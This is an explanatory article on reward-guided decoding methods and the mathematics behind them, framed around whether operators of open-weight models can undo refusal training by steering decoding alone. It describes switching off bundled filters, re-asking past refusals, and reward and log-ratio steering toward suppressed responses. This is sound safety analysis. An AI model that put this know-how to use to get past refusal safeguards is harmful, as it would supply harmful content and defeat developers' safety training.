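# Reward-guided decoding and the removal of safety behaviour from open-weight language models

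## What does a person who downloads an open model control?

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model while it produces text. A second model scores possible continuations, and the software that runs the language model favours those with high scores. The language model's parameters, or weights, do not change. Researchers have used such methods to make text less toxic or more accurate, but the methods could also favour responses that a developer trained the model not to give. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, because whoever runs such a model also runs the software that picks its words.

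### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so an early token can change the probabilities of all the later ones.

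*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, defines decoding as the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into sequences, as distinct from training and prompt writing. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token every time. It can miss a good sentence that begins with a slightly less probable word, and its output tends to be repetitive. The usual alternative is to draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability.

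Temperature, top-k and top-p affect which token is drawn. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 87% and the last token's falls below 2%. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so at temperature 1, k = 2 gives the first two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. At temperature 1, it keeps two tokens with p = 0.9 and one with p = 0.6. Unlike top-k, top-p keeps fewer tokens at steps where a few tokens hold most of the probability.

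The model's weights determine the logits for a given text, and the operator's software then uses them to choose the next token. The software will sometimes pick a token with a 2% probability unless a cut-off removes it, so the model can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next.

### What training puts into the weights

Training has several stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example. When Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it adds George W. Bush's name and continues with fragments of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives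 Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

The further training usually begins with instruction tuning, where the developer trains the model, still by next-token prediction, on chosen examples of questions with good answers. Preference training follows. People or other models compare whole responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

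These later stages can use much less compute than pretraining. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base model. Lambert thinks a light recipe of this sort mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. He rejects the stronger claim that it only teaches style, because reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. If later training mostly rearranges what pretraining supplied, a model that refuses a question may still have the knowledge to answer it.

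Preference training often relies on a reward model, a model that gives a response a single number for how well it meets some preference. The common version is itself a language model with its final layer replaced or extended so that it outputs a score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and its central assumption is that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

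P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by adjusting the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of each choice's probability. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. A score has no meaning apart from the preferences used in training, and Lambert stresses that it is at best a proxy for what people want. A reward model trained on the choices of judges who valued safe answers will rate a refusal highly, but one trained on other judges' choices may not.

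A standard reward model gives a finished response a single score. Other versions score each token or each step of an argument, which makes them better suited to guiding decoding, where the response being scored is still incomplete.

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can use example refusals, preference pairs in which the refusal is the chosen response, or both. When a prompt is harmful, the training raises the probability of tokens that open a refusal and lowers the probability of other tokens. This change is stored in the weights, so it is included in the download. But the training only shifts probabilities, and the operator controls the software that turns them into text.

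### Four levels of access

How much of this a user can access depends on how the developer offers the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems for a company's internal use, through hosted services and programming interfaces, to full public release, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public. For decoding, it helps to classify these options by what the user receives.

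| Access | What the user receives | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Finished responses | The prompt, the number of attempts, and which response to keep |
| Partial token probabilities | Responses, with probabilities for a few likely tokens at each step | The same, with better information about near misses; some services also let users raise or lower chosen tokens |
| Full logits | A score for every token at every step | The entire choice of the next token, if the service lets the user continue from it |
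| Weights | Everything the model computes | Every decoding step, the model's internal signals, and the weights themselves |

A user who receives only text can guide the output crudely by requesting twenty responses and using a reward model to choose among them, but the choice is limited to what the service returns. Someone with full logits can add another model's scores to the target model's before each token is chosen, and so shape a response as it forms. A person who downloads the weights has the full logits, because they are in the memory of that person's own machine, and can also retrain the model.

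The provider of a hosted model has defences that do not depend on the weights. Typically, one filter checks each request for harmful prompts before it reaches the model, and a second checks the answer. The provider can also log what each account does and ban people who misuse the service. When a user runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the software sends text straight to the model and prints the output. If the developer supplied a filter with the download, the user can leave it switched off, a step that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, says that monitoring and bans require control over access, which the developer gives up on release.

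How much control a person has over an open-weight model depends more on where the model runs than on its licence. If a company hosts the model behind its own filters, its customers have text-only access, while others can run the same weights at home without filters.

The developer also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it excessively flattering and encouraging of self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not replace the copies on other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats such releases as irreversible. After release, the developer can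 influence those copies only through what training left in the weights, which for most models means refusal training.

### The question, and three outcomes that look alike

The question is whether a user who changes only the decoding, and leaves every weight as the developer released it, can recover behaviour that refusal training suppressed. This is narrower than asking whether open-weight models are safe.

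Removing the refusal will not give a model knowledge that it did not learn in pretraining.

A person who has the weights can also alter them, and people routinely do, so the condition about the weights may seem artificial. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim of tamper-resistant training is to make this laborious. Guided decoding deserves separate study partly because a defence that makes retraining laborious may do nothing against someone who doesn't retrain the model.

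Successful steering can mean three things, which studies do not always distinguish. The weakest is that the model does not refuse, though it may agree at first and then ramble, change the subject or offer a harmless substitute. The second is a harmful answer, which supplies content that addresses the forbidden request. The third is a competent harmful answer, which would actually work and matters most for serious misuse. Steering can achieve the first without the third, because pushing a model away from its own probabilities may also make its answers worse.

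*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) studies a different way around refusals and shows how a careful evaluation can partly separate harmful help from a mere failure to refuse. One of its two automated judges rated each answer from 0 to 5 for how far it would help someone do harm, and placed harmful answers in categories that distinguished actionable instructions from incomplete refusals. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 4 and the second judge also labelled it harmful. This test is much stricter than searching for phrases such as "I cannot", but it does not establish whether the answering model is competent, because a judge model can rate instructions as detailed and persuasive even when they are wrong.

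In comparison runs without any manipulation, each harmful request was put to the models 115 times. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. A study of guided decoding that allows many attempts therefore needs an unguided baseline with the same number of attempts, so that the effect of repetition isn't mistaken for the effect of guidance.

Competence is easiest to measure on tasks with a checkable result. AISI runs models in simulated computer networks and counts how many steps of an attack they complete, so no judge has to estimate how good an answer is. On one network, the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A comparable test in chemistry or biology would itself be dangerous, so researchers use judges and related but harmless questions instead.

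### How capable the downloadable models are

The value of an unrefused answer depends on the model that gives it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached those scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

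The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 171 for the newest closed models. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the preceding model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again over the autumn.

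An open model half a year behind the frontier is still very capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an experiment from late October in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Refusals have not been much of an obstacle in such tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused a few requests from AISI's evaluators, mostly on reverse-engineering tasks, but the evaluators got past these refusals by asking again.

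## How can a reward model steer text without changing the model?

Asking a model again after it refuses, as AISI's evaluators did with DeepSeek V4-Pro, leaves the outcome to chance. Scoring the text with a reward model makes the outcome depend less on chance. There is an exact mathematical answer to how strongly the operator's software should favour high-scoring text, and most practical methods approximate it.

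### The trade-off between reward and change

Let x be a prompt and y a complete response. The target model gives y the probability p(y|x), and the reward model gives it the score r(x, y). The operator wants a new distribution over responses, q(y|x), that earns a higher reward on average. Always returning the top-scoring response would earn the most, but reward models make mistakes, and that response may be nonsense. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the target model:

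maximise Σ_y q(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The sum runs over all possible responses and gives the expected reward. The penalty contains the KL divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y|x) · log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) )

The logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as q shifts probability to responses that the target model rarely gives. The positive number β sets how heavily divergence is penalised, and 1/β is the guidance strength.

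*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised decoding, derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities q(y|x) must add up to one. To enforce this, the derivation adds a multiplier, λ, and sets the derivative with respect to each q(y|x) to zero:

r(x, y) − β · ( log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Rearranging shows that q(y|x) equals p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1/Z(x):

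q*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, which means that it has a single peak, so no other distribution does as well.

Suppose a model answers a question formally with probability 0.98 and informally with probability 0.02. A reward model scores informal answers 1 and formal answers 0. With β = 0.25, the weight of informal answers becomes 0.02 × e⁴, or about 1.09, while the weight of formal answers stays at 0.98. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives informal answers a share of about 53%. With β = 1 their share is only 5%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.8%.

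This kind of guidance can only raise the probability of text the model could already write. If the target model gave informal answers zero probability, their share would stay at zero for any β. The outcome therefore depends on how much probability training has left on the favoured responses.

The target model's tendencies also survive in a milder form. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues show in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) that even with a perfect reward, q* can give the worse of two responses a higher probability, if the original model favours that response strongly enough to outweigh the difference in reward. In the example, the formal answer starts out 49 times as likely as the informal one. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the informal answer's odds by only about 7, so the model still answers formally 87% of the time.

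### Why the next token depends on a forecast

The formula describes complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Computing Z(x) directly would require scoring every possible response. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sums needed for an exact next-token rule grow exponentially with response length.

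The form of that rule is still easy to find. Write y_≤t for the first t tokens of a response, and add up q* over all the complete responses that begin with them. The total is the probability that the target model would write this opening, times the average of exp(r/β) over the endings that it would go on to write, divided by Z(x). Dividing this by the corresponding total for the first t − 1 tokens gives the probability of token t:

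q*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ p(y_t | x, y_<t) · exp( V(x, y_≤t) / β )

V(x, y_≤t) = β · log E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | x, y_≤t ]

∝ means "proportional to", and E is the average over endings sampled from the target model. V is the value function, a forecast of what a partial response is worth. *PITA* (2025) gives a proof by induction from the last token backwards.

Suppose formal and informal answers can both begin with "Thanks", and after this word the model finishes informally half the time. The average reward is then 0.5, but with β = 0.25 the value is about 0.83. The value is higher because the software will keep favouring informal wording at later tokens.

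*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) describes estimating the value of a prompt by sampling several responses from the unguided model and averaging over them. Rare responses make this estimate unreliable. In the formal/informal example, ten samples contain no informal answer 82% of the time, and the estimate is then 0 instead of the correct 0.18. Sampling endings for every candidate token would also be very slow. Researchers therefore usually train a model, called a prefix scorer, to predict the value of a partial response from its text.

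Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained their prefix scorer to predict a different quantity, the plain expected reward:

E[ r(x, y) | x, y_≤t ]

For "Thanks" this is 0.5 instead of 0.83. Mudgal and colleagues proved that weighting tokens by this quantity is optimal when the software steers the next token and the unguided target model writes the rest. They acknowledge that this problem is more restrictive than optimising whole responses. The two quantities are nearly equal when guidance is weak. As guidance gets stronger, the exact value gives more weight to the best endings, even rare ones.

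*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small decision tree to show that the two forecasts can lead to opposite choices. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the target model has a 5% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns nothing, so the expected reward is 0.05. A scorer based on expected reward favours the left branch, and stronger guidance increases that preference. The exact value of the right branch is about 0.70 when β = 0.1, so the exact rule multiplies the odds of going right by roughly 400. The difference matters most when the response the reward favours is rare, as a harmful answer should be after refusal training.

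Zhou and colleagues used a scorer built from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to guide Llama models on mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, their exact-value scorer raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1% to 78.4%. The expected-reward scorer reached 77.8%, but with a KL divergence of 6.39, compared with 2.65 for the exact-value scorer. On harder competition problems, the exact-value scorer raised the same model's accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, while the expected-reward scorer lowered it slightly to 24.9%.

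The formula may not explain the whole gap, because Zhou and colleagues also trained their scorer on text generated under its own guidance, and a second round of that training improved its results. The scorer can be much smaller than the model it steers. In the experiments, the 1-billion-parameter scorer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on competition problems from 60.6% to 63.1%.

### Selecting responses, blocks or tokens

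Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method and needs only finished text. The operator draws N responses from the target model, scores each one with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. There is no β to set. Instead, a larger N means stronger guidance, with a limit on how far the output can drift:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The limit on divergence is about 1.4 for ten responses and 3.2 for sixty-four. Because it grows with the logarithm of N, each further increase in guidance requires many more samples. In the formal/informal example, informal answers reach a 53% share after about 37 draws. The limit is then 2.6, but the actual divergence is only about 1.4, because many draws have tied scores when there are just two kinds of answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives closer estimates that account for the probability of the individual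 response.

Always choosing the highest-scoring of N responses gives only coarse control over the trade-off between reward and divergence. Soft best-of-N chooses among them at random, with better odds for higher scores, and its output converges on q* as N grows. Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026), in *ExpBoN*, introduced a version that adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest, and proved that it converges exponentially fast. Combining it with a method for faster generation substantially reduced computation at comparable accuracy.

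Blockwise selection applies the same idea to pieces of a response. In the version Mudgal and colleagues introduced, the target model writes K continuations of M tokens each. A prefix scorer rates them, the software keeps the best, and the target model writes K new continuations from there. The software can discard a poor opening before the model writes the rest, and the user sees text after M tokens instead of waiting for K full responses. The limit on divergence is the best-of-K limit multiplied by the number of blocks.

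Mudgal and colleagues first tested this with a reward for length, which can be measured objectively. Blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. When the reward was a model's score for helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection improved the dialogue substantially and tokenwise guidance improved it little, but neither matched best-of-K. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse trade-off.

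Tokenwise guidance steps in at every token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the general rule:

score(y_t) = log p(y_t | x, y_<t) + w · r(x, y_≤t)

Here w is the guidance strength, and r can be a reward model's score for the partial response or a prefix scorer's forecast. The target model computes its logits, and the software takes the k most probable tokens as candidates. The scoring model rates the text with each candidate added. The software then picks the candidate with the highest combined score, or converts the scores into probabilities and samples from them. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) explains the limit to k candidates as a way to avoid rating the entire vocabulary. The limit also prevents the software from choosing a token outside the top k, however high its reward.

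The early tokenwise methods differ mainly in their scorers. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) used a small model, based on GPT-2, trained to predict the final reward from every prefix. This model reads text in one direction and can reuse its earlier calculations as the response grows. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applied an ordinary reward model to each prefix. This raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the guided text as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. Controlled decoding can also work tokenwise, using its trained prefix scorer instead of the reward model.

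The three approaches differ in where they use compute. In the table, L is the length of the response in tokens, and each run of the target model produces one token.

| Approach | Runs of the target model | Runs of the scoring model | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N × L | N | Finished responses |
| Blockwise, K continuations of M tokens | K × L | K × L / M | The ability to continue a chosen partial response |
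| Tokenwise, k candidates | L | k × L | Token probabilities at every step, and control over the choice |

For a 300-token response, best-of-10 takes 3,000 runs of the target model and 10 of the reward model. Tokenwise guidance with ten candidates takes 300 runs of the target model and 3,000 of the reward model. Which method needs less computation depends on the relative size of the two models. Rashid and colleagues calculated that tokenwise guidance with ten candidates added 47% to the computation for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model when the reward model was about twenty times smaller. With the much smaller GPT-2 Large as the target, the same method added 4.3 times the original computation. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the computation needed for a single response.

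A scorer can also rate every token in the vocabulary in one run, instead of running once for each of the k candidates. Zhou and colleagues tried both designs and found that rating candidates separately was about one percentage point more accurate.

Guidance adds computation in a different way for diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *FastGuide* (2026) found that step-by-step guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long as unguided best-of-N. Recomputing only a few positions at each step cut this to 0.9 to 1.3 times, but also reduced the advantage over best-of-N from 0.6–1.0 reward points to 0.1–0.65.

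### Reward models and unfinished text

Applying an ordinary reward model to fragments, as ARGS does, is flawed because the model is trained on comparisons of complete responses, which don't determine how it should score a partial one. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give fragments arbitrary scores.

A reward model can score every fragment as zero and give the correct reward only at the final token. Such a model ranks finished responses correctly, but it can't guide decoding until the last token, when it is too late to change the answer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) defines the token-level reward this way. Tokenwise methods therefore have to predict the final reward from partial responses, because the original reward doesn't provide that prediction.

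Rashid and colleagues addressed this by training the reward model on the openings of responses. If people preferred one response to another, they labelled every opening section of the preferred response as better than the matching section of the other. An individual label may be wrong, since a good response can begin badly, but with enough data the score reflects how often an opening leads to a preferred response. The resulting rule is still not exactly optimal, because it implies a different objective for each length of text.

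In a test on summarising Reddit posts, this training raised the average reward to 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and −0.11 for unguided sampling. Best-of-10, which scores only finished text, reached 2.2. On dialogue, the fragment-trained method scored −0.88, only slightly better than ARGS at −0.97, while best-of-10 reached 0.17. Best-of-N beat tokenwise guidance on dialogue in tests by both Rashid et al. and Mudgal et al., so guiding each token does not always give better results than choosing among finished responses.

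*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead trains its reward model to score a fragment by the reward of its best possible completion. As β shrinks to zero, the exact value function approaches this reward.

### When stronger guidance makes the text worse

Even a reward model that is good at scoring incomplete responses makes mistakes, and strong guidance steers the text towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

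To see how this happens, suppose that in the formal/informal example one response in 10,000 is a meaningless string of slang, and that the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1.5. With β = 0.25, nonsense makes up about 2% of the output and informal answers make up 52%. With β = 0.1, informal answers rise only to 57%, while nonsense rises to 43%. With β = 0.05, 99% of the output is nonsense. The expected reward rises each time β is lowered, so an operator who watched only the reward would think the guidance was still improving.

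Lin and Zhang observed the same pattern in practice in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026). They ran best-of-N on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. As N increased from 2 to 48, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward of the selected answers kept rising. Zhou and colleagues found that controlled decoding with very strong guidance scored below the unguided model on grade-school mathematics. Mudgal and colleagues reported results only for divergences below 10, because above that the steered model showed significant signs of fitting the reward model's errors.

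Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, calculated how much errors in value estimates can distort the choice of a token. If no estimate is off by more than η, the share of probability that ends up on the wrong tokens can reach tanh(η/2β). For errors of up to 0.1, the worst case is about 20% when β = 0.25 and about 76% when β = 0.05.

Their alternative is a filter that removes tokens whose estimated value falls below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. An error in a token's estimated value then matters only if it moves the token across the threshold. If the unguided model answers safely 90% of the time and the value estimates are exact, a threshold of 0.3 interferes with at most about 5% of the responses that would have been safe anyway. Learned estimates are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues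 calibrate the threshold on a separate set of safe responses.

With random noise added to the value estimates, the filter produced a higher share of harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. This is weak evidence about robustness, because controlled decoding ran at a guidance strength too low to amplify errors much. At that strength, 0.2, it can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most 22%. On one of the three datasets, heavy noise lowered the filter's share of harmless answers by 6 percentage points and did not lower controlled decoding's, although the filter's share was still higher. The same Llama model labelled the training data for safety and judged the results, so some of the filter's advantage may come from matching that model's mistakes.

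Another protection is to limit the candidate tokens. Berdoz and colleagues found that choosing each token purely for its reward produced degenerate text, because words needed for grammar often receive no special reward. They therefore used the reward to choose only among tokens with at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. Such a limit keeps the text fluent, but it also excludes any token that is very unlikely under the target model.

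### Going beyond the model's own candidates

Best-of-N, blockwise selection and tokenwise guidance over the top k tokens all depend on the target model to propose good candidates. Lin and Zhang's method, gradient-guided reward optimisation, reduces this dependence. It intervenes where the target model is uncertain, meaning its probabilities are spread over many possible next tokens. The software computes the gradient of the reward, which estimates how the score would change with each possible token, and uses it to choose a token to insert. The target model continues from that token. After a few attempts, the software keeps the continuation with the highest reward.

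Lin and Zhang tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a reward model of the same size. In one test, they fixed the opening words of Llama's responses to harmful requests so that it began by complying, then measured how often the guidance failed to steer Llama back to a safe answer.

| Method | Harmful compliance | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Time for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 44.1% | not given |
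| ARGS | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1,455 minutes |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 52.5% | 1,293 minutes |
| Gradient-guided | 26.2% | 54.0% | 367 minutes |

The gradient accounts for less than half of the safety gain. When Lin and Zhang replaced the gradient step with ordinary sampling and kept the rest of the procedure, harmful compliance still fell to 38%. The speed advantage depends on the task. On a dialogue test with short answers, the method took 252 minutes, while best-of-64 took 201. The gains were smaller with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where harmful compliance fell from 67.8% to 59.4%. Lin and Zhang suggest that the method works better on larger models, but the smaller model also had a weaker reward model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of model size from that of reward model quality.

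A scorer can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks, as well as choose between good and bad versions of what the model normally writes. Zhou and colleagues used a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. Ordinary training had taught the model the faulty shortcut of picking an arm at random and following it to the end. Several standard methods of further training failed to correct this, but guidance from the scorer brought accuracy close to 100%. The model could already write every path, and the scorer could tell which one was right.

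### Using a scorer on a different model

An operator who wants to steer a new model may not have a scorer made for it. A value function predicts how a particular target model will finish a response, so in principle each target needs its own. Rashid and colleagues therefore criticise controlled decoding as hard to transfer between models.

Mudgal and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging for the operator. They trained prefix scorers on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and used them, without retraining, to steer two other PaLM 2 models. Blockwise selection still performed about as well as best-of-K. They also steered a version of the small model that had since gone through preference training, and the combination gave the best trade-off they measured. However, all these models belong to one family, so the tests do not show whether a scorer would transfer as well between models from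 different developers.

An ordinary reward model avoids this problem when it scores finished text, because the score does not depend on which model wrote it. The reward model still has to match the operator's preference, and training one requires suitable comparison data. Berdoz and colleagues do without a separate reward model by comparing the probabilities that two versions of the same language model assign to each token.

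## How can the difference between two models act as a reward?

Berdoz and colleagues compare two versions of a model. The difference between them can act as a reward because fine-tuning makes the responses it rewards more probable. Anyone who has a model's probabilities from before and after fine-tuning can measure that change and use it to score new text.

### Recovering the reward

For a known reward r, the best guided distribution is q* = p · exp(r/β) / Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this formula backwards. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

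r(x, y) = β · log( q*(y|x) / p(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same objective as guided decoding, so q* can stand for a tuned model and p for its untuned version:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

The logarithmic term is the log-ratio reward, which is positive for responses that tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely.

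The formula works in the formal/informal example. With β = 0.25, guidance raised the share of informal answers from 2% to about 53% and cut formal answers from 98% to about 47%. The log-ratio rewards are 0.25 × log(0.527/0.02), or 0.82, for informal answers and 0.25 × log(0.473/0.98), or −0.18, for formal ones. The original rewards were 1 and 0. Both recovered values are 0.18 too low because they leave out the prompt term, but they still differ by exactly 1.

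The prompt term is impractical to compute, but it doesn't affect the choice between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that rewards differing only by such a term imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. But the log-ratio can't be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

To simplify training, Rafailov and colleagues put the log-ratio into the formula for the probability that a judge prefers one response to another. The prompt term cancels, so a developer can train the language model directly on preference data without first building a reward model.

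Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that any tuned model is the optimal solution for some reward, namely its log-ratio to the untuned model, however the developer tuned it. This is the reward the developer intended only if training penalised divergence from that same untuned model and reached the exact optimum. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, a study that combines tuned models to predict the outcome of further training, warn that reinforcement learning in practice may use no KL penalty and may stop short of the optimum. The log-ratio then still measures what training changed, including side effects.

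### Moving the reward to another model

The model that supplies the reward need not be the one that writes the text. A log-ratio from two small models can guide a large one:

q(y|x) ∝ p_large(y|x) · ( π_tuned(y|x) / π_untuned(y|x) )^α

The exponent α is the guidance strength. In practice, the software applies this rule to each next token. Suppose a large model is starting a letter and chooses between two opening words. A small model tuned on informal letters prefers "Hi", and its untuned version has no preference. With α = 1, the calculation is:

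| Next token | Large model | Small tuned | Small untuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Large × ratio | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dear" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| "Hi" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The last column divides 0.28 and 0.48 by their sum, 0.76. The large model now gives "Hi" a higher probability than "Dear", although by a smaller margin than the small tuned model does, because the calculation still includes the large model's original probabilities, which favour "Dear". With α = 2, the probability of "Hi" rises to 87%, and with α = 0.5 it is 46%.

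Software usually adds α times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits, then applies the softmax. This gives the same result as using log-probabilities, because a model's logits at a given step differ from its log-probabilities by the same constant for every token.

### What is lost token by token

The formula describes whole responses, and applying it to each token separately gives a different distribution. In the example, dividing by 0.76 made the probabilities add up to one. The divisor at each step depends on the words chosen so far. An exact calculation would use those differences to make some openings more likely and others less likely, whereas the token-by-token rule divides them out at every step.

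Suppose exactly one token follows each opening word. After "Dear", the large model tends to choose tokens that tuning made less likely, with an average ratio of 0.5. After "Hi", the average ratio is 1. The exact rule would halve the weight of "Dear" from 0.28 to 0.14, giving it a 23% chance. The token-by-token rule gives it 37%, because that rule doesn't depend on how the large model will continue.

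The log-ratio forecasts how the small untuned model's responses would turn out, not the large model's. *From r to Q* (2024) describes text generation as a series of decisions, one per token. *TreeBoN* (2024) explains that in this framework, the log-ratio for a token acts as an advantage, a measure of how much choosing that token improves the expected outcome. Adding up the log-ratios over a partial response shows how much the forecast, called the value function, has changed since the start. This avoids a weakness of ordinary reward models, whose scores for partial responses can be arbitrary. If the small untuned model is used in place of the large model and α is 1, the token-by-token rule is exact, but it only reproduces the small tuned model.

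Hamidieh and colleagues offer some evidence that the approximation can be good enough. They tuned small Qwen3 models on different rewards, combined their log-ratios token by token, and compared the result with a model trained directly on the combined reward. When the rewards came from reward models, the combination achieved 78% to 108% of the trained model's gain. All the models were tuned from the same model, which made this easier than guiding a much larger one.

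A similar reward does not guarantee similar text. When Hamidieh and colleagues used models tuned on fixed pairs of responses, the combination could match the trained model's reward. But its KL divergence from the trained model was lower than the untuned model's in only 13 of 32 cases.

### From detoxification to guiding larger models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this arithmetic to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 Large before it was interpreted as a reward. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic internet comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert). At each step, they added the expert's logits to the target model's and subtracted the anti-expert's, weighting both by α = 2. For ordinary prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 12.8%.

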